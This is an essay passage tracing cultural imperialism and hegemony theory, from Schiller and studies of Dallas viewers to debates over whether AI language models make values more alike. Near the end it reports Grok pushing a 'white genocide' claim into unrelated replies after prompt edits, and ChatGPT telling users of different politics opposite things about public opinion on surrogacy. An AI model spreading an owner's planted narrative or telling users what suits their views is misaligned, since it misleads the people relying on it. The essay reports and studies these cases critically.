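# Cultural imperialism and AI language models: whether a few developers' models make societies' values more alike

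## Cultural imperialism, hegemony and how a language model is made

Cultural imperialism is the thesis that powerful countries impose their culture on weaker ones, through media and other institutions, in ways that serve their power. Scholars developed it in the 1960s and 1970s with television, news agencies, advertising and comic books in mind. It has come back into use with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because a few companies build the leading models and people in nearly every country use them.

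Suppose a woman in Lagos has a steady job and a younger brother whose university fees are due. Her husband thinks they have already paid enough for her side of the family. She asks a chatbot built in San Francisco what she should do. It could start with her savings and her right to say no, or it could start with her duties as an elder sister and perhaps suggest an uncle who could talk to the husband. Either might be good advice, and a man in Lucknow whose parents object to the woman he wants to marry could get the same two kinds of answer. If the model favors the same kind of answer every time, if millions of Nigerians and Indians ask it such questions, and if they act on the replies, then family life in Nigeria, India and the United States may slowly grow more alike. This shrinking of the differences between societies is called convergence. Researchers have begun to test whether these three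 conditions hold.

Cultural imperialism and hegemony are two older theories of how a powerful group's outlook spreads, and people often conflate them. The theory of hegemony comes from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci.

### Schiller and the export of commercial broadcasting

The best-known version of the imperialism thesis comes from Herbert Schiller, an American economist who turned to studying communications. His *Mass Communications and American Empire* (1969) is less about American programmes than about the American way of running a broadcasting system. Before television, the United States was the only rich industrial country that left radio almost wholly to advertisers; in Europe, state broadcasters were the norm. By the mid-1960s, private interests wholly or partly controlled television in more than fifty countries, and all but a few of the world's ninety-five television systems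 carried commercials.

Schiller traced the change to American manufacturers. A company like Procter & Gamble, with sales of over $2 billion a year, could not easily grow another ten per cent at home, so it looked overseas. American private investment in foreign manufacturing grew from about $2.3 billion in 1943 to about $22 billion in 1967. Advertising agencies followed their clients abroad; McCann-Erickson, for example, had 70 offices in 37 countries. The agencies needed airtime, so they and their local business allies pressed governments to allow commercials on state channels, and Britain gave way in 1954. Where a government refused, commercials tended to reach its public from neighbouring countries. Swiss television accepted commercials largely because Swiss manufacturers knew that their customers were watching Italian and German channels. All-India Radio dropped a thirty-year policy against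 advertising after Indian companies began to buy time on Ceylon Radio, which listeners could pick up all over India.

Poor countries had even less choice. Many could afford television only as a package that tied them to foreign programmes and sponsors. Schiller called these countries "practically defenseless" and feared that consumer advertising would determine how they developed, whatever their planners intended.

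The state plays a part in Schiller's account, but a smaller one than the phrase "American empire" suggests. He cited a 1967 congressional hearing on communications and foreign policy, at which Joseph Klapper of the broadcaster CBS described popular music as a sort of entryway for Western ideas. Elsewhere in his 1969 book, he linked commercial expansion to military and industrial power, and treated communications as a decisive part of how the United States extended its influence. American Foreign Relations' *Cultural Imperialism*, a reference article, presents him as accusing the communications industry of a conspiracy to manipulate minds. That is hard to reconcile with the book, where he called it a mistake to look for an "international cabal" and attributed the outcome to firms openly pursuing sales. Evidence that nobody planned a cultural takeover would therefore not count against later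 applications of his theory.

The definition of cultural imperialism that later writers quote most comes from Schiller's *Communication and Cultural Domination* (1976). He defined it as the sum of the processes that bring a society into the modern world system, as its ruling layer is "attracted, pressured, forced, and sometimes bribed" into shaping local institutions to fit the values and structures of the system's centre. *Reconsidering Cultural Imperialism Theory*, a review of the literature, takes this as the theory's main proposition. Schiller described a process that works through local elites, and he listed attraction first, so even for him imposition did not always mean force. He was also thinking of decolonisation, and asked what a national movement gains from years of struggle if the defeated ruler's values remain.

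His evidence came from trade figures, company accounts and executives' remarks. It documents the spread of commercial broadcasting well, but gives much weaker support for the last step, in which audiences turn into consumers on the American pattern. For this he relied on the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm's sketch of a new human type, *homo consumens*, and did not measure anyone's values. Most of the later objections to the theory, which came from research on actual viewers, are to this step.

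### Media imperialism and Donald Duck

In 1977 the British scholar Oliver Boyd-Barrett proposed a narrower definition that was easier to check. Under this definition, which *Reconsidering Cultural Imperialism Theory* reprints, media imperialism exists where another country's media interests put substantial pressure on the ownership, structure, distribution or content of a country's media "without proportionate reciprocation of influence by the country so affected". The definition doesn't cover intentions or what viewers come to believe, so a country could meet it even if its people took none of the imported media seriously. Many of Boyd-Barrett's colleagues thought it too narrow for that reason, but it gave them something they could count.

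Hester (1974), in *Mass Communications*, described a three-week study from 1971 of the Associated Press, one of the five global news agencies of the time. The agency's Latin American bureaus sent 1,636 items to New York, which passed 128 of them, under eight per cent, on to its main American wire. Crime and criminal violence made up about 14 per cent of what the bureaus sent and 48 per cent of what New York passed on, while education and the arts disappeared altogether. The study covered what Americans could learn about Latin America, not the reverse, so it bears on the last clause of Boyd-Barrett's definition, the missing return flow. In fairness to the agencies, Hester noted that American editors often did not use the stories they received about Africa, Asia and Latin America, because they believed their readers had no interest.

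Counts of ownership and flow reveal little about what the imports contain. In *How to Read Donald Duck* (1971), Ariel Dorfman, a Chilean writer, and Armand Mattelart, a Belgian sociologist working in Chile, examined the content of an import that looked harmless. They read one hundred Disney magazines. In 47 of them, the heroes met people of other continents and races, often in invented countries with names like Inca-Blinca and Unsteadystan. The locals are friendly, trusting and childlike. They own treasure they have no use for, and they give it up for trinkets. Nobody seems to produce anything. When revolution comes to Unsteadystan, the visitors from Duckburg put it down and restore the prince.

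Dorfman and Mattelart argue that such stories hide labour and conflict, making wealth look like luck and poverty like innocence. They thought the comics were more effective because adults regard children's entertainment as apolitical. The count of 47 stories is reliable enough, but the rest of the argument depends on the judgement of two openly hostile readers who were writing satire as well as analysis. Their evidence comes only from the comics, not from the children who read them.

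The book appeared when Salvador Allende's elected socialist government was nationalising Chile's copper mines but had far less control over the country's media. According to David Kunzle's introduction to the English edition, Chile's most popular television channel imported about half its material from the United States, and until June 1972 American films filled 80 per cent of cinema programmes. The book sold very well but, according to Gonzalez Hernando (2019) in *Book Review*, met intense opposition from the right-wing press. After the military coup of September 1973, the new regime burned copies and banned the book.

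### The dispute at UNESCO

By the mid-1970s, diplomats had taken up the argument. A majority of governments at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, called for a New World Information and Communication Order. They wanted a more even flow of news between countries and a stronger right for each state to shape its own media. *Questioning Global Communication Power* (2016) describes the complaint as partly nationalistic and partly anti-consumerist, and notes that the majority looked to states for a remedy.

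American social science had taken a more favorable view of modern media. In 1958, Daniel Lerner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that such media would give villagers in traditional societies "psychic mobility", roughly the ability to imagine a different life, and that economic development would follow. Lerner and Schiller agreed that imported media change what people value, but disagreed about whether to welcome the change.

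The theory had its greatest political influence in 1980, when a UNESCO commission under the Irish statesman Seán MacBride published *Many Voices, One World*. *Many Voices, One World* accepted much of the complaint about imbalance but also condemned censorship. The United States and Britain defended the "free flow" of information and warned that the new order would allow governments to control reporters. The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984, Britain followed a year later, and the project faded. The warning had some basis, because a government that objects to foreign media may be protecting its people's culture, its own control of the news, or both.

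The vocabulary of imperialism returned with the internet. *Platform imperialism*, a term that the communication scholar Dal Yong Jin developed in a 2015 book, refers to most countries' lopsided dependence on the few, mainly American, companies that own the dominant digital platforms. *Digital colonialism* is a looser name for the critique of technology companies' power over poorer countries. *An intellectual history of digital colonialism* (Nothias, 2025) credits activists in the Global South as well as academics with developing it. The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* describes such language as now almost unavoidable in writing about AI, and lists *Empire of AI* and *Silicon Empires* among book titles from 2025.

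### Hegemony: rule by consent

Gramsci started from a different problem, which was why revolution had succeeded in Russia and failed in Western Europe, where Marxists had expected it first. He had led the Italian Communist Party, and he wrote his *Prison Notebooks* between 1929 and 1935, while imprisoned by Mussolini's regime.

He answered that Western rulers depended on civil society as well as on the police and the army. Civil society was his term for the schools, churches, newspapers and clubs around the state, and the teachers, priests and journalists who staffed them. A dominant group wins everyone else's consent to the general direction of social life through these institutions, and he called this rule by consent hegemony. The dominant group has to take other people's interests into account and make real concessions, though never ones that touch the core of its economic position. The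 state keeps coercion in reserve for those who refuse.

People seldom consciously decide to give this kind of consent. Gramsci thought it rested on *common sense*, by which he meant the half-examined assumptions that people in a given time and place take for granted. These are a jumble of religion, folklore, proverbs and outdated science, not the sound practical judgement that the English phrase implies. Hegemony is strongest when the dominant group's outlook has become part of common sense, because people then find the alternatives peculiar and rarely ask whether they are wrong. But Gramsci also believed that common sense contained a core of "good sense", drawn from experience, on which critics could build.

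He drew a theory of political change from the same picture, using terms from the First World War. A *war of manoeuvre* is a direct assault on the state, like the Bolsheviks' in 1917. Where civil society is strong, it can still resist attackers after they capture the state, so they need a *war of position*, a long contest for the schools, the press and the associations in which people form their views.

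Chile illustrates this well, although Dorfman and Mattelart did not describe it in these terms. Allende's government ran a publishing house, Quimantú, which by Dorfman and Mattelart's account printed five million books in two and a half years. It also published a children's comic, *Cabro Chico*, to compete with Disney's. This was close to a textbook war of position. The conservative daily *El Mercurio* responded under the headline "Warning to Parents", accusing the government of smuggling ideology to children too young to detect it. The newspaper treated Disney's characters as part of world literature and only their replacements as political. If most readers found that view obvious, it was an example of what Gramsci meant by common sense.

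The episode also shows how the two theories differ and overlap. Cultural imperialism concerns relations between societies. Establishing it requires evidence of a foreign source, pressure that runs mostly one way, and some gain in power for the source country. Hegemony often operates within a single society, and the dominant group may consist entirely of compatriots. Establishing it requires evidence that people take a particular group's outlook for common sense. The boundary is not sharp, because Gramsci allowed that hegemony could also hold between nations, and Schiller's word "attracted" leaves room for consent. *El Mercurio* had features of both. Its owner, Agustín Edwards, came from Chile's own elite and was also a vice-president of Pepsi Cola, and the newspaper could defend an American import to Chilean parents as a Chilean paper.

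### How a language model is made

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers in two broad stages.

The first stage is pretraining. The developer assembles an enormous body of text, such as web pages, books, computer code and forum threads. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of such steps, the model can plausibly continue almost any kind of text. It also learns grammar, many facts, and how people who write online discuss marriage, money and parents.

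After pretraining, a model is a poor assistant because it may well respond to a question with five more questions, as a web page might. In the second stage, tuning, developers train it to answer, using examples of good replies, ratings in which people pick the better of two replies, or written principles that another model applies when it grades replies. Tuning uses far less text than pretraining but strongly influences the model's manner and which requests it refuses. How much each stage contributes to a model's apparent values is a separate empirical question.

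In an ordinary conversation the weights stay fixed, and only the text given to the model changes. Part of that text is usually a *system prompt*, instructions that the developer or a business using the model places before the user's first message and normally hides from the user. A bank in Lagos might use it to tell the model to discuss only accounts and to reply in Yoruba when a customer writes in Yoruba. If neither the system prompt nor the question from the woman with the school fees hints at who or where she is, the reply shows the model's *default*, the values and style it displays when it has no information about the user. If she mentions naira or her husband's village, the model can adapt to those details, though it may not.

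Models also differ in who can alter them. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so outsiders can only change the prompt and do whatever limited tuning the company permits. Others publish the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can download, run and retune these *open-weight* models without the developer's involvement, for instance with Hausa or Hindi text and Nigerian or Indian raters.

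### A yardstick for values

To judge whether a model leans towards one society's values, researchers need a record of what different societies value. Most use the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and has since run every few years in dozens of countries with largely the same questionnaire. Interviewers ask people how important God is in their lives, whether divorce is ever justifiable, which qualities children should learn at home, and whether making their parents proud has been one of their main goals in life. Researchers can ask a model the same questions and see which country's average answers are closest to the model's.

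The survey's limits affect all work that uses its data. People tell interviewers only what they are willing to say, and a national average combines people who live very differently. The figure for Nigeria, for example, combines Lagos with Kano, a mostly Muslim city in the north, and may not describe either very well.

The other shorthand term in this literature is WEIRD, for Western, Educated, Industrialised, Rich and Democratic. Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan introduced it in 2010 to criticise their own field, in which psychologists had been drawing conclusions about human beings in general from a narrow group. They cited one count in which 96 per cent of the people studied in leading psychology journals came from countries with 12 per cent of the world's population. Those people were also unusual on many measures, including individualism, ideas of fairness and susceptibility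 to certain optical illusions.

The label WEIRD fits Sweden and the Netherlands as well as it fits the United States, but the average American's views on religion differ greatly from the average Swede's. A model could therefore give WEIRD answers about God and divorce that most Americans would reject, which would not fit well with a theory about the export of American culture.

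## What research on imported films and television found

When Schiller was writing, almost nobody had measured how imported programmes affected viewers. *Cross-Cultural Broadcasting*, a review commissioned by UNESCO in the 1970s, mainly found a lack of studies "firmly rooted in data", with fear and undue optimism in their place. Over the following decades researchers counted programmes, sat with viewers in their living rooms and ran experiments in schools. They found little support for the strong claim that foreign television remakes its audience's values, and more for some weaker claims, including one about advertising that Schiller would have recognised.

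### Who sold programmes to whom

In 1973 two Finnish researchers at the University of Tampere, Kaarle Nordenstreng and Tapio Varis, began collecting television schedules from around the world to see how much of each country's programming came from abroad. Their report, *Television Traffic: A One-Way Street?*, published by UNESCO in 1974, found that the traffic was close to one-way for the United States. American stations imported one or two per cent of what they showed, while those in Guatemala and Singapore imported more than three-quarters.

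In a passage that the magazine Cinema Canada reprinted, Nordenstreng and Varis reported that Latin America took about a third of the programmes that the big American exporters sold abroad, and the Far East and East Asia took another third. But Canada, Australia, Japan and Britain together supplied two-thirds of the revenue. The exporters evidently earned their profits in rich countries and sold cheaply elsewhere, so a station in a poor country could fill an evening with imports for far less than it would have cost to make its own programmes.

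This nearly meets Boyd-Barrett's definition of media imperialism, but it doesn't show how viewers responded to the programmes. A station may buy an old American series to fill the early afternoon, when hardly anyone is at home, and those who are may laugh at it or only half-follow it while cooking.

### Encoding, decoding and *Dallas*

Most later audience research used a theory from Stuart Hall, a Jamaican-born cultural theorist at the University of Birmingham. His *Encoding and Decoding in the Television Discourse* (1973) treated communication as two separate acts. Producers *encode* an event or a story by turning it into a programme, using their professional habits and their assumptions about what is normal. Viewers then *decode* the programme with their own assumptions, which may differ from the producers'.

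Hall described three positions a viewer might take. In the dominant position, the viewer accepts the programme on its own terms. In the oppositional position, the viewer understands those terms but rejects them. He thought most people took a negotiated position between the two. His example was a worker who hears on the news that everyone must accept lower pay to fight inflation, agrees that this is in the national interest, but still goes on strike for a rise. Hall, who had read Gramsci, did not think all readings were equally likely, because producers build a preferred reading into a programme and viewers need some other source of ideas to resist it.

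The obvious programme to test this on was *Dallas*, an American serial about a rich, quarrelsome Texan oil family that aired in about ninety countries. For it to be an instrument of cultural imperialism, it had to contain an American message, and viewers in different cultures had to notice that message and understand it in much the same way.

*On Commuting Between Television Fiction and Real Life*, by Katz, Liebes and Berko, draws on a study that compared four communities in and around Jerusalem with viewers in Los Angeles and in Japan, where the serial had failed. The Israeli groups were Arabs, Jewish immigrants from Morocco, recent immigrants from the Soviet Union, and members of kibbutzim, the country's collective farms. Typically, three couples who knew each other met in one couple's home, watched an episode and discussed it. The researchers asked them, among other things, how they would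 retell the episode to somebody who had missed it.

The retellings differed by community. Arab and Moroccan viewers retold the plot in order and explained it by family ties and social position. Americans and kibbutz members talked about the characters' personalities and speculated about what might happen next. The Soviet immigrants largely ignored the plot and described the episode as capitalist propaganda. Some viewers changed the events. In one episode Sue Ellen, the chief villain's wife, takes her baby and moves in with her former lover and his father, but an Arab group remembered her going back to her own father's house, where they would have expected a wronged wife to go.

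Liebes, in *Interacting With "Dallas"*, concluded that foreign viewers used the programme to think about who they were. Some compared "them" with "us" in moral terms, some tried out unfamiliar roles for fun, and others looked for manipulation or analysed the scriptwriters' formulas. These varied responses are hard to reconcile with the idea that the programme impressed the same American message on every viewer.

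The study does not prove that viewers were immune to influence, though. In *Patterns of Involvement in Television Fiction*, Liebes and Katz found that overseas viewers were more involved in the programme than Americans were, and they discussed whether involvement makes people easier to influence. The study also recorded only what people said in an evening's conversation, and did not measure anyone's values before and after years of watching.

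In the Netherlands, Ien Ang placed a notice in a women's magazine asking readers why they liked or disliked *Dallas*, and based *Watching Dallas* (1985) on the 42 replies. Few of those who replied thought the show depicted real life in Texas, but fans found it emotionally true because its characters, though all rich, never stay happy for long. *Reading into Cultural Studies*, a survey of the field, stresses that Ang saw the fans' enjoyment of exaggerated emotion as a game played with reality and not an escape from it. People who hated the serial often called it American trash, and some fans felt they had to apologise to such critics. In this small, self-selected group, viewers already knew the charge of cultural imperialism and argued with it.

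Schiller was not persuaded by these studies. In *Culture, Inc.* (1989), which *Reconsidering Cultural Imperialism Theory* quotes at length, he asked who had ever claimed that a single serial injects a single message. He was concerned with slower changes, such as a growing taste for acquiring things, which a plot may never state openly. Two years later he added that a viewer's response to *Dallas* might draw on "half-forgotten images from a dozen peripheral encounters", so nobody could isolate the effect of one programme. This is a fair objection to the living-room studies, because a viewer can despise the characters' morals and still want a kitchen like theirs. But it also makes the theory very hard to test, since any study that finds no effect can be dismissed for looking at too little over too short a time.

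### Programmes close to home

Audiences' preferences also affected what stations bought. Joseph Straubhaar, an American scholar of Latin American television, argued in 1991 that people tend to prefer programmes close to their own culture in language, humour, dress and manners, and turn to imports when their own industry cannot supply enough. He called this *cultural proximity*. *Reconsidering Cultural Imperialism Theory* reports that by the mid-1990s Mexico's largest broadcaster, Televisa, made 78 per cent of its programming itself, and Brazil's Globo made 80 per cent. Both dominated their home markets.

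Local production costs money, however. Xu, Fu and Straubhaar, in *National Self-Sufficiency in Broadcast Television Programming*, examined twenty countries and territories at ten-year intervals between 1962 and 2001 and found that the share of home-made programmes rose with the size and wealth of the domestic audience. A country like Brazil can make the programmes its viewers prefer, while a small, poor country may show American repeats to viewers with the same preferences. Schiller's description of poor countries as almost defenceless was too broad, but it did fit some of them.

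Some countries that had imported television became exporters. *Telenovela Audiences* (1994), a review of 26 Latin American studies, described the telenovela, the region's prime-time soap opera, as probably the most watched type of television in the world. English-speaking academics meanwhile kept discussing the same few works, including those on *Dallas*. Korean serials won large audiences across Asia in the 2000s. In Ethiopia, three local entrepreneurs and a foreign partner launched the channel Kana TV in 2016, and it became the most popular in the country largely by dubbing Turkish dramas into Amharic. Turkey is far from Ethiopia, which suggests that "close" can mean having similar ideas about family and propriety as well as sharing a language.

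Media scholars call the reworking of foreign forms with local material *hybridity*. The telenovela, for example, developed partly from serials that American soap manufacturers sponsored on Cuban radio. Latin American writers gave the form its own length, plots and treatment of class. This can be seen as creative borrowing, but Schiller could have cited it as proof of his original point, since advertiser-funded broadcasting had spread along with the soap operas.

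### How large the effects were

People's living-room conversations show how they interpret a programme but not how much it changes them. To estimate the change, researchers mostly asked people how much foreign television they watched, asked about their opinions or habits, and calculated the correlation between the two. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation that the two measures have in common, which is one per cent for a correlation of 0.1 and nine per cent for 0.3.

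Elasmar (1993), in *Analyzing the International Direct Broadcast Satellites Debate*, searched for every quantitative study on the subject and found 28, though he had expected a large literature. The examples below come from his summary. Not all the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and education, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Viewers | Programmes | Outcome | Association |
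|---|---|---|---|
| 1,214 students in Taiwan | American | Perceptions of the United States | −0.02 to 0.06 |
| 605 people in Venezuela | American | Values | −0.05 to 0.15 |
| 226 students in South Korea | American | Adoption of American norms and values | −0.18 to 0.33 |
| 401 people in Trinidad | American | Adoption of American values | 0.33 |
| 414 people in rural Minnesota | Canadian | Knowledge of Canada | 0.22 to 0.40 |
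| 96 people in Belize | American | Consumerism and buying American goods | 0.26 and 0.50 |

On some questions, Korean students who watched more American television were further from American norms. The Minnesota result suggests that people learn facts from foreign programmes fairly readily, but the same viewers' values barely varied with their viewing. The largest figure, from Belize, comes from the smallest sample. Belizeans who watched Mexican television bought more Central American goods and fewer American ones. Television may have influenced what they bought, but family ties could also explain the pattern. A Belizean with cousins in Los Angeles, for example, might both watch American programmes and buy American shoes because of them.

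Most of the studies could not show which of these explanations was right. Twenty-six of the 28 questioned people only once. Nine did not measure how much foreign television people watched and assumed that they saw what stations broadcast. Seventeen used only students. Elasmar thought the effects looked weak overall, but he called this speculation.

Two groups then used meta-analysis to combine results statistically. Ware and Dupagne (1994), in *Effects of United-States Television Programs on Foreign Audiences*, found a small but statistically significant association between watching American entertainment and foreign viewers' attitudes, perceptions and behaviour. The association was larger in studies that used English-language questionnaires, perhaps because people who can answer in English already have more contact with the English-speaking world. Elasmar returned to the question with the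 psychologist John Hunter in 1997. They described the overall effects as "very weak" and suggested that even these might arise because people who already liked foreign things sought out foreign television. According to *Reconsidering Cultural Imperialism Theory*, only 11 per cent of the 177 studies they gathered had used cultural imperialism as their framework, so much of this evidence was not designed to test Schiller's claims.

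Small correlations are also normal in research on television viewing of every kind. Across 406 samples, the average correlation between how much people watch and how they picture the world is about 0.11. Foreign programmes may have had a weak influence partly because television in general has a weak influence.

Experiments give better evidence of cause. *The cross-cultural effects of American television programs on Nigerian audiences*, a doctoral dissertation, describes an experiment with 482 secondary-school pupils in Kaduna, Enugu and Ibadan, which lie in the home regions of Nigeria's three largest ethnic groups. Some pupils watched ten hours of American talk shows, comedies and music videos, with commercials, while the rest watched ten hours of Nigerian entertainment. Afterwards the two groups differed in what they knew but not in their values, attitudes, beliefs or behaviour. However,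 ten hours is short compared with the years over which children might watch such programmes.

East Germany provided a much longer natural experiment. West German television reached most of the country, but hills and distance kept it from some districts. In *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*, Bursztyn and Cantoni compared what people in the two kinds of district bought after the country moved to a market economy. Those who had been able to watch Western channels did not spend noticeably more in total, but they favoured the types of goods that Western television had advertised most heavily before reunification. Their choice of goods is the best evidence for Schiller's account of advertising, though the lack of a noticeable difference in total spending shows a limit to advertising's effect.

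Stories can still persuade people. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pooled 77 randomised comparisons from twelve countries, which tested film, television and radio dramas and involved 24,380 people. Compared with people who got no message or an unrelated one, audiences moved towards the drama's message by between 0.21 and 0.32 standard deviations, depending on whether researchers measured behaviour, attitudes, intentions or beliefs. For attitudes, that would move a typical person about eleven places up from the middle of a group of 100 ranked by agreement with the message. The shifts were of similar size when researchers measured them after a delay, and programmes made purely to entertain persuaded people about as much as those made to educate. Effects were smaller in everyday settings than in laboratories.

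These experiments did not focus on foreign programmes. They also measured opinions on the drama's main subject, such as HIV or immigration, whereas an evening of imported television has no single message. Still, the experiments rule out the reassuring interpretation of the *Dallas* research, that active viewers take from a story only the ideas they already had.

The main study of whether societies' values are converging is *Cosmopolitan Communications* (2009), by the political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart. They ranked countries by openness to the outside world, media freedom and public access to media. They then used the World Values Survey to see whether regular users of the news media in the most open countries held distinctive values. These users did differ somewhat, but national culture mattered much more, and the gaps between societies did not close over the quarter-century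 they could examine. Norris and Inglehart attributed this to "firewalls": trade barriers, censorship, poverty, and the values people learn early from family and neighbours. The survey recorded how people used media but not which country's programmes they saw, so Norris and Inglehart had to infer foreign influence from a country's openness.

### Who is imposed upon?

John Tomlinson, a British sociologist, argued in *Cultural Imperialism* (1991) that even large measured effects would not establish imperialism, because the word implies that somebody's will has been overridden, and it is often unclear whose. In the early 1980s the French culture minister, Jack Lang, attacked *Dallas* as a symbol of American cultural imperialism, while millions of French people were choosing to watch it. Lang could not simply be taken to speak for French culture, because a nation contains many ways of life, and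 the people who claim to speak for it usually belong to its elite. A critic could argue instead that the viewers did not know their own interests, but that would dismiss the judgment of the people the critic wants to defend from domination.

Tomlinson's second argument was about modernity, by which he meant city life, wage labour, mass media, and the idea that people should choose how to live. He thought much of what critics call Americanisation was part of the spread of modernity, which had unsettled older ways of life in America and Europe too. He thought this change did some harm, because people who gain the freedom to choose a spouse or a career can't easily go back to having those things settled for them, and modern institutions are poor at replacing the meaning that tradition gave. But he thought "loss" described this better than "imposition", and he preferred to speak of globalisation,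 which is a less planned process than imperialism.

The argument works less well against Schiller's version of the thesis than against some others. Schiller had already denied that there was a plan, and his definition of cultural imperialism included attraction. He could also have replied that people choose from what is available, and that American manufacturers had helped decide what was available.

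Later political economists have developed this reply. In *Transnational Media in a Digital Age*, Artz (2022) accepts that the United States no longer dominates the industry but argues that ownership still matters, even with active audiences and local hits. One of his examples is *Run*, a Tamil thriller and romance about a rich girl and a poor boy, which the Indian broadcaster Sun TV made with the British advertising group WPP. He writes that calling it British cultural imperialism would explain very little. In his view, Indian and British owners share an interest in using Tamil material to sell a consumer lifestyle to the Tamil middle class. On this account, cultural proximity and hybridity do not protect against individualist or consumerist messages, which may spread further when presented in local form. Two of the successes above fit this pattern. Kana TV now belongs to the French company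 Canal+, and Netflix, a Californian company, paid for the Korean hit *Squid Game* and kept the rights.

Artz documents the deals thoroughly, but he relies on his own reading of the plots for their message, as Dorfman and Mattelart did with Disney. He does not show that audiences became more individualist. Fejes, an early critic whom *Reconsidering Cultural Imperialism Theory* cites, warned in 1981 that media imperialism was becoming a "pseudo-concept" that could explain anything. A theory that counts both American serials and their local replacements as evidence runs that risk. The point about ownership still holds, because viewers who reinterpret a programme have no say in which programmes get made or who profits from them.

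### What the findings depended on

The audience studies cover broadcasting from the 1960s to the 1990s, which had several features that helped viewers stay detached from what they watched.

Broadcasters could dub an imported programme or cut a scene, but otherwise every audience saw the same story. The characters in *Dallas* expressed the same views on marriage whether the viewers were in an Arab household or on a kibbutz. Only viewers could fit the story to local life, and they did so with their own ideas. The fixed content also made research easier, since Liebes and Katz could check every retelling against the same episode.

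Viewers also generally knew that they were watching something foreign. The names, houses and subtitles in *Dallas* made this clear, and much of what viewers told researchers drew on this knowledge, including the comparisons of "them" with "us", the Soviet immigrants' suspicions and the Dutch complaints about American trash. Dubbing and animation make a programme's origin less obvious, which is partly why Dorfman and Mattelart worried more about Donald Duck than about cowboys.

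Many people could also watch local programs instead. Mexicans and Brazilians had serials in their own languages, often liked better than imported ones, while viewers in small markets had fewer. This may help explain why some of the largest associations in Elasmar's summary come from Trinidad and Belize, though two countries are weak evidence for a general pattern.

Finally, people watched together, or at least watched the same thing on the same night. The researchers in Jerusalem arranged the discussions they recorded, so they may have heard more criticism than they would have on an ordinary evening. But they chose groups of friends because they thought people made sense of television by talking about it together. One friend might object to Sue Ellen in Dallas and another might defend her, so that by the end of the evening viewers had their neighbours' opinions to consider as well as the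 programme.

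## What these theories predict about language models

A chatbot's reply has few of the features that helped viewers distance themselves from *Dallas*. When the woman in Lagos asks about her brother's fees, the model writes an answer for her alone. The answer may contain nothing that looks foreign, and she probably reads it without a friend there to disagree. Unlike a viewer of *Dallas*, though, she can reply that the model has misunderstood her family. The findings on television therefore don't transfer directly, and writers who apply the older theories to language models have had to rework the argument. The most developed version starts from Gramsci.

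### Zuckerman's argument from hegemony

In *Gramsci's Nightmare*, a lecture at the University of Copenhagen, Zuckerman (2025) argued that language models could make a hegemony, or ruling outlook, very hard to dislodge. He takes from Gramsci the idea that such an outlook lasts only while institutions keep renewing it, which gives opponents openings for a "war of position", a gradual struggle to change the culture. Zuckerman fears that models will renew the ruling outlook automatically.

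His argument begins with the people who wrote the training text: Wikipedia editors, journalists, academics, Reddit users and the bloggers of the 2000s. Although each developer selects different text, they all draw on the same stock of digitised writing, so he expects their models to inherit much the same WEIRD outlook. He counts himself among those responsible, since his own blog supplies about 400,000 tokens of C4, a collection of web pages widely used for training, and ranks 42,458th among its sources. Indonesian has some 200 million speakers by his figure, but too little text online to contribute much.

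He then argues that this outlook is hard to remove, and his main evidence is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok's answers named Musk as one of the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, the social network he owns. Zuckerman says Musk's programmers rewrite the system prompt when Musk dislikes such answers. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed white genocide in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and its replies mentioned instructions to accept this as real. Zuckerman infers that subtler methods, such as tuning Grok on texts Musk agrees with, must have failed.

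Gaps in what people have written on the web are also hard to notice, because models usually answer even when they lack the relevant information. A Kashmiri colleague of Zuckerman's asks ChatGPT to write the openings of stories. It does well with a young man in London or Paris, but for Srinagar, Kashmir's largest city, it supplies generic details of a poor country that might convince an American but not a Kashmiri.

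The last step is a feedback loop in which people publish what models write and developers train later models on it. Automatic moderation could strengthen this loop. If a moderation model that processes Burmese poorly wrongly deletes certain posts, those posts never become training text, and the next model learns even less about what Burmese speakers think.

The Grok story is the weakest part of Zuckerman's argument. He assumes that Musk's engineers edited the prompt only after trying everything else, but a company may edit a prompt because it is quick. He also cites a study in which Grok and four other models agreed on nearly every claim they judged, but these included factual matters such as whether the Earth is 6,000 years old, on which models can agree because the evidence is overwhelming. He also warns that owners can change what a model tells millions of people by editing its prompt.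 If so, the views of old bloggers matter less than he argues.

It is also unclear whose hegemony this would be. Gramsci's dominant group ruled, but Zuckerman says the values in the models are closer to his own than to Musk's. If so, the owners of the models and the people whose outlook the models reflect are different groups. A follower of Gramsci could reply that writers and academics have often won consent for rulers they disliked. That may be right, but someone would have to show how the outlook of Wikipedia editors protects the position of technology companies, which the lecture mostly assumes.

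Zuckerman thinks the outcome is still open. He hopes language communities will build their own models, and cites Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand. It got 2,500 people to record 300 hours of spoken Māori in ten days, and used the recordings to build a transcription system. He admits that the archive is probably too small to train a large language model.

### Common sense that adapts to the user

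In Zuckerman's account, language models repeat one outlook to everybody. The Italian media scholars Murru and Selva (2025) think hegemony could work just as well through replies that differ from user to user. In *Senso comune artificiale*, a study from the University of Bergamo and Luiss University in Rome, they call chatbot output "artificial common sense", meaning familiar, plausible talk that could have come from anyone.

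In November 2024, the researchers asked ChatGPT 4.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in Italian, about surrogacy. Italy had recently made it a crime for its citizens to use surrogacy even abroad. The researchers used six profiles, posing as a man or a woman who was right-wing, left-wing or silent about politics. After each opening statement, they asked further questions, such as why Italy bans surrogacy when other countries allow it, and what the chatbot's own opinion was.

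Both chatbots discussed the law on surrogacy first. They also repeatedly raised ethical and religious objections, the exploitation of poor women, and medical or psychological risks. Within these themes, they adjusted their answers to the user. Only left-wing women received the feminist argument for self-determination, and women were told more about religion than men were. ChatGPT told right-wing women that the public was united against surrogacy, but told left-wing men that the debate was complex and polarised.

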